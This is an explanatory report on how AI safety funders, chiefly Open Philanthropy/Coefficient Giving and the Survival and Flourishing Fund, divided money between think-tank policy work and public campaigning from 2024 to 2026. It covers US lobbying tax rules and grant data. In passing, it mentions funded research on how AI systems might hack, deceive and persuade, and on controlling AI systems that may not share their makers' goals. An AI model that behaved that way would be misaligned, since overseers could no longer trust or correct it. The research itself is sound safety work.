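# How AI safety funders divided money between inside-track policy work and public campaigning, 2024 to 2026

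## Two ways of influencing AI policy, and the rules on paying for them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Part of the field does technical research, and another part tries to influence government policy, such as which tests a company must run before it releases a model, who pays when a model causes damage, and whether anyone may build certain systems at all. Nonprofits do much of the policy work, and a few large donors provide most of their funding. A small number of grant decisions can therefore determine whether an approach to AI policy grows or disappears.

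Those donors have mostly been choosing between two approaches. Inside-track policy work tries to influence officials directly through research, fellowships, expert advice and private meetings. Public campaigning uses advertising, petitions, organising and protest to change public opinion and so put pressure on officials. The choice reflects a disagreement about what is stopping officials from acting. If they lack workable proposals and staff who understand the technology, a donor should fund analysts and fellowships. If they understand the problem well enough but see no political reason to oppose a rich industry, more analysis won't move them, but angry voters might. Either approach can serve advocacy, which is work to get a particular policy adopted. Policy research on its own isn't advocacy, at least until somebody uses it to push for a bill.

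Organisations sit at various points between the two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, is close to the inside end. Its researchers publish on AI and national security and brief officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a lobbying group that asks members of Congress to support particular measures. ControlAI, which began in Britain, runs public campaigns that urge citizens to write to their legislators about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. PauseAI is a protest group whose volunteers demonstrate outside AI companies' offices and call for a halt to work on the most powerful systems.

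This classification is approximate, because ControlAI's staff also brief legislators in person and PauseAI's American branch sends people to meet congressional offices. A donor to either group therefore funds some of both approaches.

In 2023 this choice looked less pressing, because governments seemed willing to listen. Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit that year, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the US government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government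 dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. Supporters of inside-track work could conclude that trusted experts who framed AI as a national security issue were now more valuable than ever, and that noisy campaigns would only confirm officials' suspicions. Those who favored public campaigning could conclude that there were no officials left to persuade. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws did not settle which side was right, because lobbyists and public campaigners had both worked against the ban.

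### What US law counts as lobbying

Most of the money is American, so US tax law strongly affects what it can fund. The basic legal form is the 501(c)(3) charity, named after a paragraph of the tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and its donors may deduct their gifts. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress, traces the lobbying limit to 1934 and the election ban to 1954, when then-Senator Lyndon Johnson added it on the Senate floor.

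The Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in 1983, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise lobbying and had not stopped anyone from speaking. The justices also pointed out that a group could work around the limit by running two organisations, a charity to receive deductible gifts and a separate body to lobby. Several AI groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety, have done this.

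Lobbying has a narrower meaning in US tax rules than in ordinary speech. Under the Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), which nonprofits use to file their annual return, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is "grassroots lobbying" only if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act, for instance by printing a senator's phone number or supplying a petition to send. An expensive television advertisement can therefore be grassroots lobbying, even if no volunteers are involved. Nonpartisan research is exempt even when it argues for a position, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. Answers to a committee's written request for technical advice are also exempt.

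These definitions let charities do a lot to influence policy without it counting as lobbying. A think tank can send every Senate office a fair-minded study that favours licensing AI developers. Meeting with an agency about how it will apply an existing law generally does not count either. A billboard warning that superintelligence could kill everyone is not grassroots lobbying if it mentions no bill, but it becomes grassroots lobbying if it adds a bill number and "call your senator". Charities therefore have to limit the last step of a campaign, when they ask the people they have persuaded to press for a vote.

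The three-part definition of grassroots lobbying applies only to charities that have opted into a set of numerical limits under section 501(h) of the tax code. Other charities fall under the vaguer "no substantial part" test, where courts look at all the circumstances, including how much time the organisation spends on lobbying. Chung notes that under this test an appeal to the public about general policy positions can count as lobbying even when it names no legislation. Courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, but have never set a fixed limit. Opting in looks safer for a group that campaigns in public, yet fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so, according to a 2012 article that Chung cites.

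### The 501(h) limits, worked through

The numerical limits depend on a charity's total spending for its charitable purposes. Take one that spends $2 million a year. It may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of whatever remains:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same limit as $225,000 plus 5% of the budget above $1.5 million. That comes to $250,000, or 12.5% of the budget. Under the U.S. Code, the charity can spend at most a quarter of that amount, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

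Suppose the charity spends $100,000 on meetings with congressional staff about a bill and another $100,000 on advertisements telling people to call their representatives. Its $200,000 total is within the overall ceiling, but its grassroots spending is $37,500 too high, so it owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $9,375. More seriously, a charity loses its tax exemption if its average annual spending over four years exceeds 150% of either ceiling, which here means $375,000 for all lobbying or $93,750 for the grassroots part. Spending $100,000 a year on such advertisements for four years would exceed the grassroots threshold.

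The allowance also becomes a smaller share of a charity's spending as the charity grows. The overall ceiling stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, and the grassroots ceiling stops at $250,000. A national advertising campaign for a bill could use that up quickly, so a donor who wants to fund one has to look beyond charities.

A small charity with thousands of committed members can do more than its budget suggests, for two reasons. The limits apply to spending, so volunteers' hours don't count toward them. And if a charity asks only its own members to write to their legislators, the IRS counts the cost as direct lobbying, which has the larger allowance.

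### Foundations, donor-advised funds and the groups they struggle to pay

A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), but it gets its money from a few sources, typically one family. Congress gave foundations stricter rules than other charities, and they may not opt into the 501(h) limits. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying and attempts to influence elections among the spending that triggers a penalty tax, which covers both direct and grassroots lobbying as the IRS defines them. According to Chung, the foundation pays 20% of the amount spent, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the spending in time, while a manager who knowingly approved the spending can personally owe up to $10,000. A foundation that put $1 million into a lobbying campaign would owe $200,000 straight away.

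Foundation money can still fund lobbying indirectly. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may support a charity that it knows lobbies, provided that it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. In the agency's example, a charity tells its funder that a small part of its work is trying to change a state's mental health laws. The grant stays untaxed even if the charity later spends it on that lobbying. So a foundation could pay for most of the $2 million charity's budget, and the charity could still spend up to its $250,000 limit on lobbying. This suits think tanks that do a little lobbying, but it does very little for an organisation whose whole purpose is to lobby.

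Such an organisation is usually a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare organisation". It may lobby without limit, even as its only activity, so long as the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also take part in elections if that is not its primary activity. A foundation can give to a 501(c)(4), but the IRS taxes the grant unless the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means supervising and reporting on how the recipient spends the money. Even then, the recipient cannot spend the grant on lobbying, though it can spend it on other work, such as writing a report.

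Donor-advised funds face much the same obstacle. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity, and the donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and recommends grants later, sometimes years later. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes payments from such an account for any purpose that is not charitable, and it requires the same kind of supervision when the recipient is not an ordinary charity. Without a rule like this, a donor could deduct the gift first and send it to lobbyists afterwards. The sponsor bears the legal risk and does the paperwork, and many sponsors turn such requests down. Recent changes to the tax law may be making these restrictions matter more, by moving money into accounts that lobbying groups will have trouble drawing on. Greenberg (2026), in *Charitable giving shifts to targeted gifts as new tax rules bite*, reports that donor-advised funds are gaining ground as financial advisers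 help wealthy clients adjust.

The super PAC, a political committee that exists to influence elections, is at the far end of the range. It may accept unlimited gifts from individuals, companies and unions, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. It may spend without limit for or against federal candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or a party. Super PACs must report their donors, although the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that these reports do not always show the original source of the money. Charities and foundations may not be involved with super PACs at all.

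Disclosure rules are weaker for 501(c)(4) groups. Since 2020, they have had to report the amounts of large donations in their annual IRS returns but not the donors' names, though they must keep the names on file. Published grants therefore show foundation money far better than personal gifts to lobbying groups, and totals for AI advocacy spending based on published grants are likely to be too low.

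### What a $100,000 gift costs the donor

Individuals giving their own money are not bound by the foundation rules and can give to whomever they like. However, contributions to a 501(c)(4) are generally not deductible as charitable gifts, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*, so a $100,000 gift costs the donor the full $100,000.

A gift to a charity costs less, but in 2026 the saving shrank for the rich. Consider a married couple with an income of $2 million who give $100,000 in cash and nothing else that year. Two new rules apply to them. Kraschel and York (2025), in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, describe a floor: gifts below 0.5% of income no longer earn a deduction. For this couple the floor is $10,000, which leaves $90,000 to deduct. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions*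 (2026) explains the other rule, which cuts the value of each deducted dollar from 37 cents to 35 cents for people in the top tax bracket. That bracket begins at $768,700 of taxable income for a couple. The saving on federal income tax is

35% × $90,000 = $31,500

and the gift costs them $68,500. If earlier gifts that year had already used up the floor, the whole $100,000 would be deductible and the cost would be $65,000. Under the old rules it was $63,000.

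For the same after-tax cost of $68,500, a donor can give $100,000 to a charity or $68,500 to a 501(c)(4). The lobbying group therefore has to do about 1.46 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Before 2026 the figure was 1.59, so the new law slightly reduced the disadvantage. The tax difference should not decide the matter for a donor who believes lobbying is several times more effective than research, but it probably does for one who thinks the two are roughly equal.

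The handicap varies a good deal between donors. For a couple with an income of $20 million, the floor is $100,000, so if they gave only that amount in a year, they would get no deduction and the charity would lose its advantage. Kraschel and York estimate that nearly 86% of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026 and so will not itemise their gifts. From this year, these taxpayers may each deduct up to $1,000 in charitable gifts (IRS, 2026), which saves someone who pays tax at 22% at most $220. Small donors therefore lose very little by choosing a lobbying group, which is some help to organisations that rely on small donations.

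The tax treatment of donated shares also matters, because much of the wealth in technology is held in shares that have risen enormously in value. A donor who gives such shares to a political committee owes tax on the gain, as if they had sold them, but a donor who gives them to a 501(c)(4) does not. The law professor Philip Hackney argued in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee that Congress should close this gap. Until it does, a founder with such shares has a reason to prefer a 501(c)(4) to a super PAC.

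### Who the large funders are

The table shows what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and were likely to give in 2026. The figures cover all AI safety work, most of which is technical research, training and other non-policy work.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
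| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
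| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20 million |

One person compiled these numbers in mid-2026 from grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, and many are estimates, some of them rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving counts only grants that it made public. Longview's 2026 figure is double its total for the first half of the year. The SFF figure is the midpoint of a range of $20 million to $40 million, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion, across all causes, will go to AI safety. Money that one funder gives through another may be counted twice.

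Even allowing for errors of that size, funding is clearly concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounted for about three-quarters of the 2025 total. Its giving is expected to more than double in 2026, but its share is expected to fall to a little over half because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation will grow even faster. It also makes much larger grants than SFF. In 2025 its 226 public grants averaged nearly $1.8 million, while SFF's 89 grants averaged about $390,000. An organisation that Coefficient Giving turned down in 2025 could not have found another funder of similar size.

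## Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving

Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs belongs to outside donors, usually Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient's staff find and investigate projects and recommend grants, but the donors decide whether to fund them. A group seeking support for AI policy work therefore has to persuade both the staff and the donors. Staff who expect the donors to object have little reason to spend weeks on a proposal.

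For years the second step, approval, was close to a formality. At first it meant an email to Tuna, according to Alexander Berger, the chief executive. A commenter reproduced his remarks under *An update from Good Ventures*, a public discussion of the foundation's plans. As the organisation grew, its staff made many decisions on their own. Berger later said Tuna wanted to be more involved again, so some decisions would reflect the couple's views. He stressed that Open Philanthropy had only ever made recommendations and did not control their fortune.

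### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The donors used that power in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not take on new causes by default. The exits made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with every strategy, and that the decision was its own, not the staff's. It acknowledged that it was probably passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them.

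The statement did not name the sub-causes. Grantees and commenters worked out much of the list: the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, human genetic engineering, and the community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The exit that mattered for AI policy was from some right-of-center advocacy in the United States. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy grants, confirmed it in late 2024, writing that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of such work. He did not specify which kinds, but he called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they might change.

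Moskovitz explained his reasons at length in the public discussion. His comments now appear as anonymous because he has since deleted his account, according to the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He objected to people attributing the exits to public relations. He argued that he had enough money, but that every cause he funded also used up energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress, which he wanted to save for the causes where he had most conviction. He was prepared to live with fear of retribution for the couple's national political work, but not to take on the burdens of funding insect welfare, because he had thought about it for a long time and remained unconvinced.

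Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his grantees did later. In 2019 the couple's money went to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco prosecutor. Many people in the city blamed the couple, though Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. When a commenter suggested endowing an independent body that could make the awkward grants, he replied that he had once proposed this, but his team had told him critics would still hold him responsible. He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either.

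His comments, though not about protest, suggest a reason not to fund it. A donor who expects to answer for everything his grantees do will be more comfortable funding a think tank than a volunteer movement whose actions the foundation can't predict. He did not draw this inference himself.

The effect on grantees was uneven. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost the funder that had supported much of its work on shrimp, insects and wild animals. A spokesperson said in a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but that other animal projects had no secure funding.

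Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, had more trouble with funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for work other than the forum. By November 2024 Lightcone was asking the public, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's explanation that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, although most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI risk, as far as Lightcone knew, still thought LessWrong well worth supporting. If Lightcone was right about the staff, their support was not enough to secure money from Good Ventures.

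Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, went further and called the policy a blacklist. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had told him an organisation doing any work in an excluded area might lose its funding for everything else. Moskovitz did not accept the whole charge, but he agreed that he had used "broad strokes", because judging grantees one by one had not worked. Habryka also guessed that most forms of broad public communication about AI could not get funding unless they closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals, but he cited no rejected proposal as evidence.

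Open Philanthropy said it would apply a higher funding bar to proposals likely to need much of Good Ventures' attention. The funding bar is the expected value per dollar that a project must reach to be funded. A controversial project therefore has to clear a higher bar than a quiet one to get the same grant.

### Muehlhauser's account and Habryka's reply

Muehlhauser set out his view of the policy in late 2024, when Republicans were about to take control of the White House and both houses of Congress. He thought people in the AI safety community had misread what his organisation funded and why. He wrote that outsiders could not tell from a refusal why a project had been turned down, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the staff thought a project was good but better suited to another donor. For example, a group working on European policy might do better with European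 money, and some groups would prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies.

He also said that little money had gone to advocacy because he and his colleagues were very unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were the most serious, when they might arrive and what would help. They had therefore put most of their AI money into developing talent and into basic knowledge, such as the data on AI progress that the research group Epoch AI collects. The AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves, preferring to fund many groups that disagreed with one another and let them debate the policies. Muehlhauser denied that this made their grantmaking timid, saying that organisations his team had supported regularly pushed for rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed.

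Uncertainty is a good reason not to campaign for a particular bill, but a weaker reason to avoid public campaigning altogether, since a campaign can tell people that a danger exists and that officials are neglecting it. The argument is also weaker for anyone who thinks dangerous systems are close, because talent and knowledge take years to produce benefits.

Habryka accepted much of the description but disputed the overall impression it gave. He thought Good Ventures was the funder that mattered, because it supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. When it declined a project, the proposal went to a loose group of outside donors who, by Muehlhauser's account, turned down most of what they saw. A founder considering work with the American right could see this and choose something else. Habryka also worried that staff who had to stay on good terms with Good Ventures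 would gradually come to underrate whatever it disliked. Neither man was a neutral observer, since Habryka's organisation had lost money through the exits and Muehlhauser was defending his employer.

Muehlhauser answered that the 95% figure was wrong, especially for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share in 2024 was above 90%, though he conceded that it could be much lower in AI policy, which he knew less about. His calculation discounted grants that outside donors would have made anyway. When he was shown a pooled fund as a counterexample, he estimated that outsiders were contributing about $20 million a year and that Open Philanthropy deserved credit for half of it. That half, $10 million, was under 2% of the roughly $600 million a year that he thought Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice.

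Later figures let a reader check this roughly. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. Set beside Habryka's $600 million, a plain count gives

600 ÷ (600 + 100) = 86%

for Good Ventures. Crediting Open Philanthropy with only half of the outside money, as he did with the pooled fund, gives

600 ÷ (600 + 50) = 92%.

He would have won his bet by his own way of counting but lost it by the plain one, and both methods give a share below 95%. The $100 million may also include pledges that donors will pay over several years, which would make the true share higher. The dependence was probably greater for AI than for the organisation as a whole, because outside donors had given mostly to global health, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

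The two men's claims about referrals can both be true. Muehlhauser said that outside donors refused most recommendations and also that the intended recipients often got their money in the end. Suppose five donors each see a proposal, and each has a one-in-five chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

That only works if the donors decide independently. If all five dislike the same things, the chance falls back towards 20%. Donors are most likely to share a dislike of politically awkward projects, and many of the proposals that Good Ventures would have turned down were politically awkward.

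The sharpest disagreement was over conservative policy groups. Muehlhauser said he had looked for such projects for years and found only a few good enough to fund, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more. He pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that reached Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in government. Habryka thought earlier funding choices had kept Muehlhauser from meeting most of the people who could do the work. He knew of one or two right-leaning projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had thought those projects weak.

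A lack of applicants would fit either explanation, so it can't settle the question. A list of the conservative proposals that Open Philanthropy received, with its decision on each, would help, but nobody has published one.

Habryka had made a stronger claim elsewhere, that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything even slightly right of center in policy. One commenter replied only, "This is false." Commenters cited past grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and, in 2021, to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Those grants disprove the claim as a description of Open Philanthropy's whole history, but they are weak evidence about AI policy after the 2024 exits, the period Habryka had in mind.

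### Where the published policy grants went

To show what the policy meant in practice, the table sorts ten published grants for AI policy work that Open Philanthropy recommended between November 2024 and mid-2025. Each grant is classified by its recipient's main activity, unless the grant's title names something narrower. Think tanks are organisations, including university centres, that publish research and brief officials. Fellowships are programmes that train or pay individuals. Communications is work aimed mainly at the public. Lobbying groups exist to get particular laws passed, and grassroots groups work through volunteers and local members. The table leaves out technical research and general courses on AI safety.

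| Kind of recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $11.5 million; Center for a New American Security, $8.3 million; Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $5.4 million; Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), three grants, $4.0 million; Institute for Security and Technology, $0.2 million | $29.5 million |
| Fellowships | ERA, $2.3 million; GovAI field-building, $0.4 million; University of Chicago, $0.2 million | $3.0 million |
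| Communications | None | $0 |
| Lobbying groups | None | $0 |
| Grassroots groups | None | $0 |

Think tanks received 91% of the $32.5 million. The largest grant is two years of general support for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on standards, control of computing power and international agreements (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*). The next largest went to a Washington think tank that specialises in national security (Good Ventures, *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*). The Oxford and Institute for Security and Technology figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and the GovAI figures from Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

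Two of the fellowship entries are harder to classify. According to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, the ERA money paid for two research fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance, so part of it supported research that has little to do with policy. The GovAI field-building grant could as easily count as support for a think tank, which would raise the think tanks' share to 92%.

The definition of "policy" matters much more. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25.6 million in June 2025 for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. Some of its students go into government, but many do not. Including the whole grant would raise fellowships and training from 9% to 49% of the total, though the public-facing rows would stay empty. The closest thing to a communications grant is the $1.8 million that Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* lists for studying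 how AI systems might hack, deceive and persuade. Palisade's striking demonstrations reach the public, but the grant's stated purpose is research.

These ten grants are only part of the policy programme. The eight from 2025 come to about 8% of the $400 million that Coefficient Giving publicly granted for AI safety that year. The organisation has also given to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the zero in the lobbying row applies only to these ten grants and does not reflect a rule against funding lobbying. One of its policy staff wrote that it had funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the economist Sam Hammond. However, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, which has a separate lobbying arm, an "exit grant" to cover about a year of running costs.

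Unpublished money could change the pattern, and it is more likely to belong in the empty rows than in the full ones. Foundation grants earmarked for lobbying are taxed, which gives funders a legal reason to pay for lobbying in other ways. Good Ventures' list omits gifts from the outside donors whom Coefficient Giving advises, and Coefficient Giving approached those donors about the conservative groups that Good Ventures would not support. Personal gifts to a 501(c)(4) need not be made public. A single unpublished gift of $11 million to a lobbying group would bring lobbying to a quarter of the enlarged total. Large grassroots grants seem less likely to have stayed hidden, since protest groups run on small budgets and their members would notice the money.

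### Looking for other donors

The exits made dependence on one couple look dangerous. Berger (2025) also wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching its founders' target rate of spending. Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise other donors once Good Ventures reached that rate.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argued that a new donor could find projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grant Good Ventures was still willing to make. One reason was that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures. Another was that a policy group's funders affect how officials see it, so right-of-center groups gain from recognizably right-of-center donors. The staff also admitted that they had been slow to expand technical safety grants, and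 were glad that another fund had been making them.

Many grantees also did not want a single donor to supply most of their budget, so money from other donors had a matching effect. If a group will take no more than half of its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. With a cap of 40%, the same dollar lets it accept 67 cents more, and with a cap of 30%, 43 cents. The "two to five times" figure partly reflects effects like this, so it does not prove that excellent projects were going unfunded. But it does not fit well with the claim that only projects were scarce. If money for conservative policy work had been plentiful, the staff would not have needed to cite such groups as a reason for new donors to give.

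On 1 October 2025, the day before the appeal appeared, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy recommendations, case by case, and would support work on digital minds. It described neither as a huge change, since other donors had been funding such projects.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It told the press that each of its programmes had become a fund that several donors could pay into. It also had a partnerships team of ten and would draw up individual lists of grants for anyone giving more than $250,000 a year. The new structure was modelled on a fund against lead poisoning, for which twelve donors had promised over $125 million.

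A pooled fund is an odd fit for policy work because the recipient sees only one funder, so a conservative think tank gains nothing from the conservative donors in the fund. The October appeal had recognised this, noting that Open Philanthropy usually advised AI donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money. The individual lists are therefore the part of the new structure that could broaden support for policy groups. However, donors who choose from a list prepared by Coefficient Giving's staff will mostly fund what those staff think is worth funding. This arrangement gives a campaign a better chance if Good Ventures finds it too risky, but not if the staff find it unpersuasive.

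A funder's links to an AI company can also put off policy groups. The couple gave up one such link in 2025, when Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

### A policy team in Washington

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Staff writing in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* still expected most of the money for 2026 to come from Good Ventures, which would supply about $1 billion, with dozens of other funders adding to it.

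The grants the update highlights all went to research and data. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not share their makers' goals; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The update argues for hurrying because AI that could transform society may arrive within a few years. That belief weakens Muehlhauser's 2024 case for waiting on talent and basic knowledge, but it can also justify putting everything into technical work.

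The clearest change in its policy work was in whom it hired. Zachary Atran joined as a senior adviser in March 2026. He had worked for Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman active on AI, and at TechNet, a technology industry group (Coefficient Giving, *Zachary Atran*). In July, Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, took charge of US AI policy, a programme on economic growth, and government relations (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). The team had already advertised for an adviser to work on its own "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy" (Coefficient Giving, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*). Less than two years earlier, Muehlhauser had written that the AI teams spent almost no time on direct advocacy.

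Watney then recruited grantmakers for a new office-based team in Washington, with applications due by 2 August. In the job notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving expected each of them to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes far more. Two such people would allocate more in a year than the ten grants in the table combined. Coefficient Giving wanted people who were familiar with Washington's technology policy world, understood how civil society coalitions form, and could build bipartisan support that would survive a change of government. Such a coalition could include groups that organise voters, but the notice mentions neither voters nor protest.

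Coefficient Giving also closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. The call had invited research, training, general support and other projects, so any group could bring a proposal to the staff. Staff described closing a call as a trade-off for spending more time designing projects and finding founders for them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed policy advising and advocacy in important countries that others had neglected as one gap to fill. Headhunting favours people whom grantmakers already know or can easily find, and a team based in Washington will mostly know people who work there.

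Coefficient Giving has shown signs of interest in reaching a wider audience. One is the job title in its *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, which places a communications grantmaker in the AI policy team. The title is weak evidence, since strategic communications can as easily mean helping think tanks talk to journalists as advertising to voters.

The fullest explanation of how staff thought about campaigners came earlier, from a policy team member writing in a personal capacity. The writer liked a wider range of advocacy than they thought Open Philanthropy should fund, because its bar was higher and it was sometimes the wrong funder. They praised the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy declined to fund. They were unsure about PauseAI. Raising awareness of catastrophic risk seemed very good to them, and demanding a pause might prompt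 discussion of narrower rules. But the demand might also put off the experts whom officials listen to, and activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. The writer was especially nervous about winning quickly with bad arguments, and wanted advocates to avoid making enemies where possible.

Those are reasons to choose campaigns carefully, but they don't rule out funding a careful one. The writer said they would be excited to see people with a record in animal advocacy try similar methods on AI. The 2026 update and the recruitment notice add nothing on this question, and neither Moskovitz nor Berger seems to have said publicly this year whether they would pay for mass campaigning or protest. When asked to explain Open Philanthropy's reasoning on advocacy more openly, the same staff member replied that an increasingly hostile environment limited what the organization could say without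 harming its partners.

That caution has a drawback, which a commenter had pointed out in 2024 in the argument over right-of-center work. When one funder is much larger than the rest, people need to know what it won't fund. Someone who learned that Good Ventures would never support a particular kind of work might stop trying to do it and instead earn money to fund it.

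## The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives away far less than Good Ventures does, but his way of giving makes it easier for controversial projects to get funded. Coefficient Giving's staff and donors both have to agree to a grant, whereas an applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can succeed by convincing just one member of a panel.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations and "not a grantmaking entity". Its panels recommend grants, and Jaan Tallinn pays for them. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the first round distributed about $2 million in late 2019, and two rounds in 2023 distributed about $42 million in total, including $9.6 million from a sister programme. Tallinn also has a stake in public campaigning through the Future of Life Institute, which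 he helped found and fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

### From application to grant

Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) go first to the Speculators, about 40 people who can each approve small, fast grants without asking anyone else. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives their typical budget as $400,000 and names 18 of them, including Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A grant can come within a week or so, and it also qualifies the applicant for the main round. Panel members may admit applicants without one but rarely do. Over 95% of the applications past panels evaluated had a Speculation Grant, according to SFF's call for the 2026 round.

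The fund later subtracts the early money from the amount the panel recommends. A group that received $50,000 early and is then recommended for $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the panel recommends only $30,000, the group keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

Speculators have a reason to guess what the panel will like. Take the fund's own example, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 who approves a grant of $50,000. The panel later judges that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round, and Tallinn decides to pay back three times that value. Her budget becomes

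$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000.

If the panel had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have ended with $180,000. She can back a group she expects the panel to dislike, but she will have less to give next time.

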